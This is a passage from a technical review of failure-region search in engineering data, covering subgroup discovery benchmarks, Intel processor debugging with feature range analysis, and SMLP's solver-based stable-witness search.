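(1 / N) × (sum of b_i over the failures) − (F / N²) × (sum of b_i over all samples).

To limit a box to at most k features, the user adds one more yes/no variable per feature, which is 1 if the feature's bounds exclude any sample, and requires these variables to sum to at most k. Other constraints, such as a ban on two features appearing together, are just as easy to add, while beam search or PRIM might need new code for them. The solver doesn't need bins, and it returns the best box if given enough time.

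Bach proved that finding the best box with at most k features is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. One version of the problem asks whether a perfect box exists, one that contains all the failures and no passing samples. This version is hard only because of the limit on features. Without the limit, a quick test is to build a box from the lowest and highest value of each feature among the failures. If that box contains a passing sample, no perfect box exists.

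The proof for the limited version uses a table with one failure, whose features are all 0, and many passing samples, whose features are 0 or 1. The condition "feature j is 0" excludes only the passing samples with a 1 in column j. Finding k conditions that together exclude every passing sample is then the same as finding k sets that together cover a list of items, which is an NP-hard problem.

Under Khasidashvili's precision-first ranking, the ideal region is a box with as many failures as possible and no passing samples. Bach notes that finding such a box is NP-hard, even without a limit on the number of features.

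These results apply when the number of features in the description grows. If that number stays at three, the number of boxes grows only polynomially, though still steeply. When every value can be a cut point, doubling the number of samples can multiply the number of boxes by 64.

### What exact search gains

Bach compared the methods on 27 classification datasets with 106 to 9,822 samples and 20 to 168 features. He ran each search on 80% of a dataset and tested the resulting region on the rest. The last column shows how much normalized WRAcc (WRAcc divided by its maximum) fell from the search samples to the test samples when the search had no limit on the number of features.

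| Method | Possible cuts | Mean time, no feature limit | Mean time, at most 3 features | Fall in score on new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | every value | 849 s | 1,092 s | 0.122 |
| SD-Map | bins | 367 s | 9.6 s | 0.042 |
| BSD | bins | 56 s | 0.9 s | 0.041 |
| Best Interval | every value | 35 s | 14.2 s | 0.101 |
| Beam search | every value | 30 s | 12.8 s | 0.095 |
| PRIM | 5% strips | 1.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.068 |

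Without a feature limit, the solver finished about two thirds of its tasks within its limit of 2,048 seconds. Writing out the problem took 45 seconds on average, longer than a whole beam search. The times for SD-Map and BSD without a feature limit are too low, because Bach substituted runs with at most five features on the five datasets where the unlimited runs did not finish.

Beam search and Best Interval had about the same median score as the solver on the samples they searched, and a better one on new samples. Even on the 17 datasets where the solver always finished in time, the two heuristics scored close to the true optimum. With a time limit of 64 seconds, the solver's mean score on the search samples was 0.43, compared with 0.56 for beam search, which took about a third as long in total.

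The solver's better search did not produce better regions. Its boxes fitted the search samples slightly more closely, but some of that fit did not carry over to new samples. SD-Map and BSD lost less on new samples, probably because their bins prevented such a close fit, but their regions were still worse on average than beam search's. PRIM's regions were also worse, which Bach attributes to the fixed strips. But these averages come from general benchmark data and don't rule out a large loss in a table with a purely joint effect.

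The experiments also support keeping descriptions short. With one feature, methods reached more than half of the score they reached with all features. For every method except PRIM, using more than two features barely improved the score on new samples. Beam search's score fell by 0.045 on new samples with one feature and by 0.073 with up to three.

For an engineering table with ten or twenty inputs, beam search with cuts at every value seems the best default. An exhaustive search over pairs of features takes little enough compute to run as well, and it compensates for the main weakness of beam search. The solver is useful mainly when the region must meet requirements that the other programs do not support.

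### Building a region from several boxes

Each of these searches looks for a single box, but a failure region may need several. Yang and colleagues' method, AtomSD, builds the region from the leaves of a decision tree. Each leaf stores a histogram of its responses, and a built-in penalty for complexity limits the tree's size. AtomSD starts with all the leaves, which together cover the whole table. It then adds or removes one leaf at a time, always choosing the change that most increases the difference between the responses inside the region and those in the whole table, as long as enough samples remain. When no such change helps, it tries tightening the bounds of one leaf, cut by cut. It alternates between these two steps until neither helps.

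The tightening step applies to only one leaf because, by the theorem behind the method, the best region needs at most one incomplete piece. The proof starts from a region that contains parts of two uniform pieces. Swapping a small amount of one for an equal amount of the other keeps the region's size the same and shifts its mix of responses along a straight line. The measure of difference, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is convex, so it is highest at an end of that line, where one of the two pieces is completely inside or completely outside the region.

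The guarantee covers the form of the best region, but AtomSD may not find that region. The tree's leaves only approximate the true pieces, and the program selects leaves greedily because choosing the best set is NP-hard. AtomSD still had the best result in 78 of 95 combinations of dataset and minimum size. On a table of 517 forest fires, though, it found nothing better than the whole table, while two of its four competitors found a region at the smallest minimum size. Yang and colleagues report no running times, so it is unclear how AtomSD compares with beam search in speed.

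A union of several boxes is also harder to read than one box when debugging. The divergence is high for regions with unusually good responses as well as bad ones, so an engineer has to check that the region is a bad one.

### Near-duplicates among the results

The top results of a traditional subgroup search are often nearly the same. If the best box is "temperature 70 to 90", the next nine may well be "temperature 70 to 89", "temperature 70 to 90 and voltage above 0.6", and so on. Ukkonen, Dzyuba and van Leeuwen call this a crucial shortcoming in *Explaining Deviating Subsets through Explanation Networks*. Some programs drop a longer description unless it improves on a shorter one that it extends. That would remove the box with the voltage condition if the condition made no difference, but it would not remove the box that ends at 89.

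A more general remedy is to reduce the weight of samples that earlier results already cover. The best-known example is CN2-SD, a rule learner that Nada Lavrač and colleagues adapted for subgroup discovery in 2004. After each search, a sample that lies in i of the chosen regions gets the weight

γⁱ, with γ between 0 and 1.

The next search uses sums of weights instead of counts. Setting γ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting γ = 0 removes the covered samples. Some versions reduce only the weights of the failures.

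In the table with 1,000 samples, region B ranks first by WRAcc. Suppose a near-copy of B contains 190 of its 200 samples and 64 of its 66 failures. The near-copy's WRAcc is 0.041, so it would rank second, ahead of region A at 0.035. With γ = 0.5, each sample in B now counts half. The table's total weight falls to 900 and the weight of its failures to 87, which gives a base rate of 0.097. The near-copy now has a weight of 95, including 32 from failures, and its WRAcc falls to 0.025. Region A shares no samples with B, and its WRAcc rises to 0.040, so A ranks second.

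A value between 0 and 1 is usually safer than deleting the samples. If two faults have overlapping regions, the failures in the overlap are evidence for both, and deleting them would leave the second region with too little support. The order still matters because the first region keeps full credit for everything it covers.

Lower weights can also hide the real cause. Suppose a fan speeds up as the temperature rises, so "high temperature" and "high fan speed" cover nearly the same failures. Once the search chooses one, the other loses most of its score, although it may be the one the engineer needs. Ukkonen and colleagues criticize methods that discard similar subgroups, because the choice of which to keep is largely arbitrary.

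They propose measuring how well one region explains another. The measure removes region T's samples from region S and compares the failures left in S with the number that would remain after removing equally many samples at random:

explanation of S by T = (1 − share of all samples in T) × (failures in S) − (failures in S outside T).

Suppose a small region T lies inside B and has 50 samples, 40 of them failures. Removing 5% of the table at random would leave B with 62.7 of its 66 failures on average, but removing T leaves 26. T therefore explains B with a score of 36.7. B explains T with a score of 32, so T is the better explanation, as expected from its higher precision. Two regions with the same samples get equal scores, so the measure can't be used to choose between temperature and fan speed.

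In that situation, it is better to see both descriptions. Bach's alternative search takes a region and looks for another box that contains nearly the same samples but avoids some or all of the original features. With at most three features per box, beam search took between 3.5 and 8 seconds on average to find each alternative. The first alternative was a noticeably imperfect match for the original region, but the next few were almost as good as the first. An engineer can then change the temperature and the fan speed separately on the real system and see which change stops the failures.

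## What the method found in debugging Intel processors

Debugging takes up an estimated 50 to 60% of the effort of validating a processor, according to Khasidashvili's 2022 study, an industrial test of region search. *VCDiag* (2025), a paper on sorting chip failures by their likely source, gives a similar figure of 47% of verification engineers' time. Engineers usually trace a failure from one part of the chip to the next and call in an expert on each part. Khasidashvili wanted to narrow down the possibilities first by searching the test logs.

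The study examines failing tests of a real design, the power management of two recent Intel products. Some of the tests ran on an emulation platform for the full chip. No surrogate model is involved, so "failure" here always means that a test of the design failed. The search method was feature range analysis, which builds pairs and triplets of conditions from the best single ones. *Feature range analysis* reports that Intel had already used the method to find root causes in chip design, manufacturing and validation.

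### From test logs to a table

The tests exercise Package C8, one of the processor's deeper sleep states. To enter it, the processor puts its cores to sleep, empties its last-level cache, sets several voltages to zero and turns off the main clock. Waking up reverses these steps. Each run through the sequence becomes one row of the table. The validation software marks the run as a pass or a failure by checking for the events that a successful run must contain.

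The features come from the events in the log. An event is a variable taking a certain value or entering a certain range, such as the clock signal changing to 0 or a timer reading between 22,159 and 22,714. Khasidashvili describes three kinds of feature:

- whether an event occurred during the run (1 or 0)
- how many times it occurred
- whether two events of the sleep sequence occurred in the expected order or the reverse order (1 or 0 for each)

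The order of events can matter, as when a component tries to read a register while the processor is still shut down. The log of a good run would contain the same events in the opposite order. However, the occurrence features alone were enough to explain most Package C8 failures. A region in this study is therefore usually a short list of events that did or did not happen, rather than a range of temperatures or voltages.

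Events outside the sleep sequence are often the most useful. The validation software can already show at which step a run went wrong, but an event between two steps may explain why.

The tables were fairly small, with a few hundred to a few thousand rows and up to about a thousand occurrence features. With hundreds of features to choose from, a search can easily find a condition that fits some of the failures by chance.

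### Splitting the failures step by step

In one synthetic set of 447 tests, a timer with a random setting woke the processor. The search gave a high rank to a feature that records whether the main clock ever switched off.

| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clock never switched off | 115 | 0 |
| Clock switched off | 85 | 247 |

The condition "clock never switched off" has a precision of 1 and a lift of 2.2. The perfect precision is expected, because the sleep sequence requires turning off the clock, so any run where the clock stays on must fail. The condition is more useful for separating the 115 of 200 failures in which the processor never completed this step from the other 85, which need a different explanation.

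The engineer can then split the failures into these two groups and search each one again. Repeating this produces what Khasidashvili calls a root-causing tree:

1. The program searches the table and shows the engineer the highest-ranked regions.
2. The engineer picks one, which splits the failures into those inside the region and those outside it.
3. For each group, the engineer decides whether all the failures have the same cause. If so, the engineer closes the group and can give it a label.
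4. Otherwise, the program makes a new table from the failures in that group and all the passing tests, and the search starts again.

Before each new search, the program removes the features the engineer has already used on that branch and exact copies of them. It also removes any feature that matches the pass/fail column exactly, since such a feature cannot split the group. These matching features are worth inspecting before removal, because each one completely separates the group's failures from its passing tests.

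In step 4, the root-causing tree compares the 115 failures with all 247 passing tests again, so it can still find a condition that covers only some of the 115 and might point to a separate fault. An ordinary decision tree would stop at the 115 failures, because that branch contains no passing tests.

On the other branch, the next useful event was C8_ACTIONS, which is not part of the sleep sequence. Runs that switched off the clock but had no C8 actions formed their own group. The engineer can store this finding as a rule, "clock off and no C8 actions", with a label for the failure. Such rules can help to classify new failures automatically in later test runs. Khasidashvili expects them to remain valid after most design changes, because they describe violations of the intended behaviour, which usually stays the same when engineers fix a bug.

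The search also isolated a group of tests that reached the last stage before Package C8 and still failed. The engineers had to close the investigation at first because they had no data from the relevant module. When they later added that data, they found errors in the tests' own checks, which they corrected, but no bug in the processor.

Adding features in stages like this is often better than including every module from the start. Smaller tables kept each search to about two minutes at most, and an investigation took between one and about ten searches. Using regions with two or three conditions can shorten the process further, but the resulting split may make no sense to the engineer, and the search is then wasted.

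### The largest dataset

The largest dataset had 944 features and 2,826 tests, of which 2,626 failed and 200 passed. The first search returned 49 regions. These four give an idea of the range:

| Conditions | Failures inside | Passing tests inside | Precision | Lift | WRAcc as printed | WRAcc by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,619 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.076 | 0.5328 | 0.0656 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.076 | 0.5013 | 0.0027 |
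| 2 | 2,148 | 4 | 0.998 | 1.074 | 0.5262 | 0.0525 |
| 1 | 2,624 | 179 | 0.936 | 1.007 | 0.5034 | 0.0069 |

On the rescaled WRAcc scale that the study appears to use, a value just above 0.5 is close to no effect at all.

Because 93% of the tests failed, high precision was easy to achieve. The region in the last row has a precision of 0.936, but a random selection of tests would average 0.929. The region contains nearly all the failures because it contains nearly all the tests.

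The top region is a much stronger result because its single condition almost reproduced the pass/fail column. The engineer chose it for the first split, then turned to the seven failures outside it.

For the second search, the table contained only those seven failures and the 200 passing tests. The base rate fell from 93% to 3.4%, and the maximum lift rose from 1.08 to almost 30. The engineer could then split the seven failures into groups of four, two and one, and Khasidashvili reports that this fully explained them. The statistical evidence for such small groups is weak, because a search with hundreds of features to combine can easily find a region that contains one failure and none of the 200 passing tests. The conclusion must have rested largely on the engineer's understanding of the events involved.

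Range analysis includes steps meant to keep its results diverse. The 49 regions from the first search had varied descriptions, but Khasidashvili notes that the groups of tests inside them overlapped. Of the 24 regions without passing tests, 23 each contained more than 94% of the failures, so any two of those 23 shared at least 88% of the failures.

Other users of subgroup discovery have also dealt with redundancy. In *Mining Java Memory Errors using Subjective Interesting Subgroups with Hierarchical Targets*, Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2023) investigated why Java programs ran out of memory. They designed a new quality measure so that the search would return relevant subgroups that did not repeat one another.

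### Several perfect explanations for one failure

A region with perfect precision may be unrelated to the cause of a failure, and one failure can lie inside many such regions.

This problem can be serious. In the largest dataset, eight of the 24 regions without passing tests had just one condition. These eight conditions missed 7, 35, 40, 73, 110, 114, 120 and 124 failures, or 623 in total. Even if no two of them missed the same failure, 2,003 failures met all eight conditions. Each of those failures therefore had at least eight perfect explanations, not counting the triplets.

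A sequence like Package C8 easily produces explanations of this kind. If a run gets stuck before the processor empties its cache, the voltages never drop to zero and the clock never switches off. Any of these three missing events distinguishes the run from every passing test, although the last two are missing only because the first is. The log may not contain the event that caused the run to get stuck.

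Ranking perfect regions by coverage can make this worse. Suppose one fault causes 60 failures and another causes 40, and both leave the clock running. "Clock never switched off" covers all 100, so it ranks above conditions that identify only one of the faults. The largest perfect region may be a symptom that several faults share. It can still be a good first split, but an engineer who stopped there would look for one bug instead of two.

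Next to each highly ranked feature, the program lists others that are identical or very closely correlated, so the engineer can choose one whose meaning is clear. This makes the result easier to understand, but the engineer cannot tell from the data which of two identical features is closer to the cause.

The program also cannot determine when to stop. Khasidashvili notes that even if it divided all the failures into separate groups, each with a perfect description, these might not be the right groups or descriptions. Several such divisions may exist. When to stop also depends on the engineer's responsibilities. An engineer responsible for one module may only need to show that the bug came from somewhere else, while the engineer for the other module has to find the faulty code. An engineer therefore had to choose the splits and decide when a group needed no further work.

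If the search finds a cause before manufacturing, the team can change the design. After manufacturing, the cause may be a physical variation between chips that nobody can currently control, and then even a correct explanation won't reduce the number of defective chips.

Some later tools use more than a table of events to try to choose between explanations. *FVDebug* (2025) describes a language-model system for debugging failures in formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that a chip design meets its specification. The system generates several hypotheses about the cause, looks for evidence for and against each one in the recorded signals and other design information, and ranks them by confidence. On 38 real hardware failures, its first proposed fix worked in 71.1% of cases, and at least one of five proposed fixes worked in 86.8%. A working fix is better evidence of a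 cause than perfect precision, because it shows that changing the design removes the failure.

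## Searching the data and searching the model: the two methods in SMLP

Khasidashvili's processor study needed only a table of test results. SMLP (Symbolic Machine Learning Prover) also trains a surrogate model. SMLP can search the samples for regions with many failures, or it can search the surrogate with a solver. The solver can prove that the surrogate predicts a failure at every setting in some neighbourhood, including unsampled settings.

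### How the program fits together

SMLP works in a loop. One module chooses the settings to try, the engineer runs the system at those settings, and another module trains a surrogate on the results. A solver then checks, for example, whether any legal setting keeps the surrogate's response under a limit. If the real system doesn't behave as the solver's result implies, the engineer can sample again and retrain the surrogate.

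The solver can do this because a trained surrogate is an explicit formula. A decision tree, for example, is a list of if-then rules. In the most common kind of neural network, each unit outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise, so the solver treats each unit as a choice between two simple equations. Fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

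Brauße and colleagues list subgroup discovery and root cause analysis in the repository's README, alongside optimization, verification and feature selection. Subgroup discovery has its own module and uses the pysubgroup package. They also announce upcoming support for language models, an SMLP agent and a form of root cause analysis that finds the words most closely related to a text's classification, and they refer readers to a second version of the manual for details. Users can install SMLP from PyPI as smlptech.

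### Failure search as optimization in reverse

Because Brauße and colleagues treat failure search as the opposite of optimization, the same program can do both if the user reverses the condition on the response. For example, one test command in their README trains a decision tree on a toy table and looks for settings where y1 > 7 and y2 > 6. To search for violations, an engineer would ask for settings where y1 ≤ 7 or y2 ≤ 6.

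The "and" has become an "or", so a region could qualify because y1 fails in one half and y2 fails in the other. These may be separate faults, so it is probably better to search for each violation on its own.

A good design has to work at every value of the free inputs, such as temperature, so an optimizer should accept a knob setting only if it passes at all of them. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2022), in *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization*, give this guarantee for every legal combination of the free inputs. If the engineer searches for failures by changing only the condition on the response, the solver will look for a knob setting that fails at every temperature. It will miss a setting that fails only above 80 degrees, although such failures are often the ones that need explaining. To find them, the engineer has to let the solver choose the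 temperature as well as the knobs.

### Searching the samples

The manual's example command for subgroup discovery includes the options `-psg_dim 3`, which limits each description to three conditions, and `-psg_top 10`, which limits the output to the ten highest-scoring regions. The result is a ranked list of descriptions like "Rb1 at most 80 and Rb2 at least 55" in the amplifier example.

Neither option sets a minimum size for a region. In a table as small as the manual's toy example, which has ten rows and four features, a few conditions can easily single out one failing row, so perfect precision would mean very little.

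The search does not use the trained surrogate, so an engineer could run it before training one. Replacing a neural network with a decision tree would not change the regions it finds.

To search the surrogate's behaviour with subgroup discovery, the engineer has to supply a table of the surrogate's predictions, as Arzamasov and Böhm did with their random forest. Even with a million rows, the search would miss anything the surrogate does at inputs between those in the table.

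### Searching the surrogate for a stable witness

The solver does not need a table of rows. It looks for a stable witness, a setting where the surrogate predicts a failure and continues to predict one throughout a neighbourhood of a given size. Suppose high responses are bad and a failure starts at the limit L. The solver then has to decide whether this statement is true:

∃c ∈ X such that ∀x ∈ X: θ(c, x) → f(x) ≥ L.

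Here X is the set of legal settings, f(x) is the surrogate's prediction at x, and θ(c, x) means that x lies in the neighbourhood of c. The formula is true if there is a legal setting c such that the surrogate predicts a failure at every legal setting near c. The neighbourhood is often a box that extends a distance r from c in each input. In the Intel models that Brauße and colleagues tested, the distance had to be proportional to the setting. For example, a distance of 5% would be 0.5 for a setting of 10 and 5 for a setting of 100.

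The neighbourhood accounts for real parts deviating from their nominal values. An engineer who sets a knob to 8 may get 7.9. If the response is bad throughout the neighbourhood, a small adjustment won't fix it. Requiring the whole neighbourhood to be bad also filters out narrow spikes, which a flexible surrogate can produce between its training points even if the real system has none.

Consider a surrogate with one knob that runs from 0 to 10. It predicts 5 volts almost everywhere, with two exceptions:

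- Between 1.8 and 2.2 there is a narrow spike, which rises in a straight line to 7 volts at 2 and falls back to 5.
- From 5.5, the prediction rises by 1 volt per unit to 6.5 volts at 7. It stays there until 9 and then falls at the same rate, to 5.5 volts at 10.

A failure starts at 6 volts, and the neighbourhood extends 0.5 to each side.

| Setting | Prediction there | Neighbourhood | Lowest prediction nearby | Stable witness? |
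|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.0 V | 1.5–2.5 | 5.0 V | No |
| 6.8 | 6.3 V | 6.3–7.3 | 5.8 V | No |
| 8.0 | 6.5 V | 7.5–8.5 | 6.5 V | Yes |

The setting 2.0 has the highest prediction, but moving the knob by 0.2 brings the voltage back to 5. The setting 6.8 is in the wide failing interval from 6.5 to 9.5, but it is too close to the edge. The surrogate predicts failure throughout the neighbourhood of 8.0.

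The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If it extended only 0.05 to each side, the lowest prediction around 2.0 would be 6.5 volts, and 2.0 would qualify too. A rejected setting may therefore still be a real failure. If a single failure of a part can cause damage, an engineer should also search with a small neighbourhood to avoid missing the spike.

SMLP's "certify" mode checks whether a setting the engineer already has, such as one from a failing test, is a witness. In "query" mode, the solver searches for a witness.

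### How GearSAT finds a witness

The statement combines "there is" with "for every", which makes it hard to solve directly. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020), in *benchmarks intel*, provide an example of such a formula from Intel's data and note that two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, cannot solve formulas of this kind. Their algorithm GearSAT, from *Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2020), replaces the formula with a series of simpler questions:

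1. Is there a setting, outside the areas excluded so far, where the surrogate predicts a failure? If not, stop and report that there is no stable witness. If so, this setting is the candidate.
2. Is there a setting in the candidate's neighbourhood where the surrogate predicts a pass? If not, the candidate is a stable witness. If so, this setting is a counterexample.
3. Exclude every setting whose neighbourhood contains the counterexample, and return to step 1.

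In the one-knob example, the solver might propose 2.0 first and then find a counterexample at 2.3, where the prediction is 5 volts. Every setting from 1.8 to 2.8 has 2.3 in its neighbourhood, so none can be a stable witness, and excluding them removes the whole spike in one step. The next candidate might be 6.8, with a counterexample at 6.3, which excludes 5.8 to 6.8. If the solver then proposes 8.0, it finds no counterexample and the search ends.

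GearSAT widens every excluded area by a small margin δ, because otherwise the search might go on forever, with each candidate slightly closer to the edge of a failing interval. With the margin, each new candidate must be more than δ away from every rejected one, and a bounded range has room for only finitely many such points. With δ = 0.01 and a range from 0 to 10, there can be at most 1,000 candidates. With eight such inputs the limit is 10²⁴, so the search is guaranteed to end, but not necessarily in a practical amount of time.

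The margin can also cause GearSAT to miss a failing interval that is barely wide enough. In the example, a stable witness needs a failing interval about 1 unit wide, and the search could miss one up to 1.02 units wide. A smaller δ reduces this risk but may increase the number of candidates.

The engineer can also use GearSAT to find the worst stable failure by repeating the search with different limits. In the example, there is a stable witness at a limit of 6 volts but none at 7. Five more searches, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow the highest limit with a stable witness to between 6.50 and 6.53 volts. The spike's prediction of 7 volts does not count because it does not hold throughout a neighbourhood.

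In the 2022 version, Brauße and colleagues leave most of the searching to Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the values seen so far and uses it to suggest the next point to try. They use one search to find candidates with high predictions and another to find low predictions in a candidate's neighbourhood. If the candidate search suggests a point in an excluded area, the program gives the search the low value of a nearby counterexample instead of the real prediction, which steers it away. After the counterexample at 2.3, for instance, a suggestion of 2.05 would receive 5 volts instead of 6.5.

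Bayesian optimization can't prove that a point does not exist, so when it fails to find a candidate or a counterexample, the solver checks whether one exists. The final result therefore has the same guarantee as before.

### What the Intel tests measured

The published tests of the solver use data from Intel's electrical validation lab. In 2020, Brauße and colleagues released ten datasets, a receiver set and a transmitter set for each of five device names. The inputs include the channel (0 or 1), the byte (0 to 7), an integer timing value and several parameters scaled from 0 to 1, and there is a single response.

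The 2022 experiments covered six neural networks that model signal integrity (how cleanly a signal arrives) on a connection to a peripheral device. The task was to find a stable setting with the best possible response. Brauße and colleagues tried every combination of the solver and Bayesian optimization for the two kinds of search.

| Search for candidates | Search for counterexamples | Finished within two days | Times |
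|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Solver | 0 of 6 | – |
| Solver | Bayesian | 0 of 6 | – |
| Bayesian | Solver | 2 of 6 | 399 s, 1,195 s |
| Bayesian | Bayesian | 3 of 6 | 514 s, 1,107 s, 8,353 s |

The choice of candidates made the biggest difference. On one model, the solver alone went through 3,254 candidates in two days, rejected all but one, and proved only that a stable response of at least 0.80 was possible. With Bayesian optimization in both places, the program needed 76 candidates and finished in 2.3 hours with a response of 1.00.

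Whenever Bayesian optimization failed to find a counterexample to a candidate in these runs, the solver confirmed that none existed. The proofs still added certainty about the surrogate, because nobody could have known in advance that the faster search would be right each time.

Even the fastest combination left three of the six models unfinished after two days, although it had proved a response of at least 0.95 on each of them. This is partly because the computation needed for the statistical model grows with the cube of the number of points. Brauße and colleagues found this computation negligible for fewer than 50 candidates, but the advantage disappeared quickly after that.

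The repository includes two optimization runs on one of the transmitter datasets, which has eight inputs. Brauße and colleagues estimate that each run takes one to three hours. By comparison, the whole suite of 129 regression tests, which mostly check that the program still gives the same results, takes about ten minutes on an eight-core laptop.

All of these experiments concern optimization with the solver, so they do not measure how well SMLP finds failures or test its subgroup search. Khasidashvili's results on processor tests are the closest evidence for region search at Intel, but they come from feature range analysis rather than pysubgroup. Reversing the optimization gives the solver the same kind of problem, so a failure search on similar models would probably take about as long. The running times do not indicate how many of the failures found would occur in the real device.

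### How the two methods compare

| | Subgroup discovery | Stable-witness search |
|---|---|---|
| What it searches | The rows of a table | All legal settings of the surrogate |
| What the engineer supplies | Features, a response and a limit on the number of conditions | A trained surrogate, a failure condition and a neighbourhood size |
| Result | A ranked list of regions | One setting with its neighbourhood, or a report that none exists |
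| What the result establishes | The share of failures among the sampled rows | A predicted failure at every setting in the neighbourhood |
| Scale in Intel's work | Up to about a thousand features, with feature range analysis | Around 5 to 20 inputs and knobs |
| Time in Intel's work | Up to about two minutes per search | From minutes to more than two days |

The two methods give different results on the one-knob surrogate. Suppose an engineer labels 100 evenly spaced settings, from 0.05 to 9.95, with the surrogate's predictions. Thirty-two settings fail, two in the spike and 30 in the wide interval. The best region by WRAcc is 6.55 to 9.45, which contains 30 failures and no passes and is close to the true failing interval, 6.5 to 9.5. The solver's answer, 8.0 plus or minus 0.5, doesn't show either edge of that interval, because the engineer chose the answer's width in advance.

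However, the solver can rule out a pass between two neighbouring settings, which the 100 rows can't. If failures started at 6.6 volts, the solver could also prove that the surrogate has no stable failing neighbourhood of the chosen size anywhere in the range. A subgroup search that finds nothing supports a much weaker conclusion, especially when the table has few rows.

A property proved for the surrogate may not hold for the system, however. In the amplifier example, the linear surrogate predicts 6.08 volts at point B, where Rb1 is 85 and Rb2 is 55 kilohms. If both resistances may vary by 0.5 kilohms, its lowest prediction is 6.04 volts, at Rb1 = 85.5 and Rb2 = 54.5, so point B is a stable witness to a voltage above 6. But the real circuit reaches at most 5.87 volts in that neighbourhood, so it works at every setting there, even though the solver has correctly proved that the surrogate predicts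 failure at all of them. A surrogate can also miss real failures, so a proof that it has no failing neighbourhood does not show that the system is safe.

Subgroup discovery on measured data avoids this error because the failures in the data really happened. It is the better starting point for an engineer with a table of failing tests and hundreds of features. The solver becomes more useful when the surrogate is accurate, the inputs are few and the engineer needs to know about settings between the samples.

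### Using a discovered region to limit the solver

The engineer could also use the two methods in sequence, first searching the measured samples for a region with many failures, then entering its bounds as the solver's legal ranges, which SMLP's specifications already allow. The solver would look for a stable witness only inside that region. If it found one, the engineer would measure the real system there.

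The reduction could be large. If the region spans a fifth of the range on each of three inputs, the maximum number of candidates falls to about 0.8% of the original. A smaller range can also simplify a neural network, since within the region some units will always be positive and others will always output 0, leaving the solver fewer choices to examine.

The bounds need care, though, because the 2022 definition requires the condition to hold only for neighbours that are themselves legal settings. If the engineer makes 6.55 to 9.45 the legal range in the one-knob example, the neighbourhood of 6.7 shrinks from 6.2–7.2 to 6.55–7.2. The surrogate predicts a failure everywhere in that interval, so 6.7 would qualify as a stable witness, even though the prediction at 6.2 is only 5.7 volts. To avoid this, the engineer should limit the candidates to the region but let their neighbourhoods extend beyond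 it.

A simpler combination would skip the search for a witness and use the solver to check whether the surrogate predicts a pass anywhere in the discovered region. This check needs only one query, which doesn't combine "there is" with "for every". If the solver finds no predicted pass, the surrogate predicts failure throughout the region. If it finds one, a single measurement at that setting would show whether the region is too wide or the surrogate is wrong.

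Either way, the solver would miss any failures outside the region, so an engineer who wants to prove that no stable failure exists still has to search the full range. Brauße and colleagues present subgroup discovery and the search for stable witnesses as independent approaches, and nobody appears to have published a test of the two in sequence. It is therefore unknown how much time limiting the search to the region would save on models like Intel's, or how often it would exclude the failure the engineer was looking for.

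## Choosing where to sample next

In this section, a failure is again an unacceptable response of the system. A region with many failures is also a natural place for the system's next runs. Brauße and colleagues write that the regions from a subgroup search "can be prioritized for sampling", but they do not say how many runs each region should get. By default, SMLP narrows a design by choosing features rather than regions, using the same relevance and redundancy criterion as feature range analysis. Choosing features helps when a system has hundreds of inputs and no practical design can cover them all.

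### Dividing 100 new runs

In the earlier table of 1,000 samples and 120 failures, region A has 42 failures among 60 samples, B has 66 among 200, and C has 8 among 8. The other 732 samples include only 4 failures. Suppose the engineers can do 100 more runs. If these rates hold for the new runs, they can expect the following results.

| Division of the runs | A | B | C | Elsewhere | Expected failures |
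|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 6 | 20 | 1 | 73 | 12 |
| All in A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| In proportion to WRAcc | 42 | 50 | 8 | 0 | 54 |
| 80 by WRAcc, 20 spread evenly | 34 | 44 | 7 | 15 | 46 |

Putting every run into A finds almost six times as many failures as an even spread, but most of them would repeat what the engineers already know. The standard error of A's precision falls only from 0.059 to 0.036, and the runs give no information about the 78 failures outside A. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of success. Jodat, Chandar, Nejati and Sabetzadeh similarly note in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* that slight changes to a failing test can produce more failures with the same cause. The 30 or so passing runs in A may be more useful than the 70 failures, because they would raise the number of passing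 samples there from 18 to 48 and give a new search a better chance of finding the condition that separates passes from failures.

A's true precision is probably somewhat below 0.7, because the search chose A partly for its high precision in this table. C's precision is more doubtful. A region with a true precision of 0.7 would still produce eight failures in a row about 6% of the time, and the search covered a huge number of regions. Ten runs in C would be an easy check.

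Dividing the runs in proportion to a score spreads the risk, but the result depends on the score. B gets half of the runs under WRAcc, whereas C would get about half under lift. Near-duplicates also distort the division, so the engineer should remove them first. If the near-copy of B from the earlier example stays on the list, B and its copy together get two thirds of the runs.

Runs near the edge of a region show where the failures stop. In the amplifier example with Rb2 at 70 kilohms, the circuit fails when Rb1 is 50 and passes when it is 150. A run at 100 fails, so the edge lies between 100 and 150. Four more runs, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, place it between 100 and about 103. A designer choosing a safe range for Rb1 would learn more from these five runs than from fifty in the middle of the failing range. However, the edge moves with Rb2, so each value of Rb2 needs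 its own search. The method also relies on a clean boundary, because in a region like A, where 30% of the runs pass, a single pass does not mean that the edge is near.

A reserve of evenly spread runs guards against failures that the search has missed. Its value depends on how well the first table covered the space. After 1,000 evenly spread samples, there is a 5% chance of having missed a region that fills 0.3% of the space and where the surrogate always fails. If they do miss it, 20 more runs would find it only 6% of the time. After just 50 samples, there is an 8% chance of having missed even a region that fills 5% of the space, and 20 more runs would find it 64% of the time. The reserve matters most early on, or when the first table came from tests chosen for other reasons.

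### What uneven sampling does to the next table

If the engineers put all 100 runs into A and 70 of them fail, A will have 160 of the 1,100 samples and 112 of the 190 failures. This changes the scores even though the system is the same.

| | Before | After, unweighted | After, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.120 | 0.173 | 0.120 |
| Lift of A | 5.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| WRAcc of A | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.035 |
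| WRAcc of B | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.042 |

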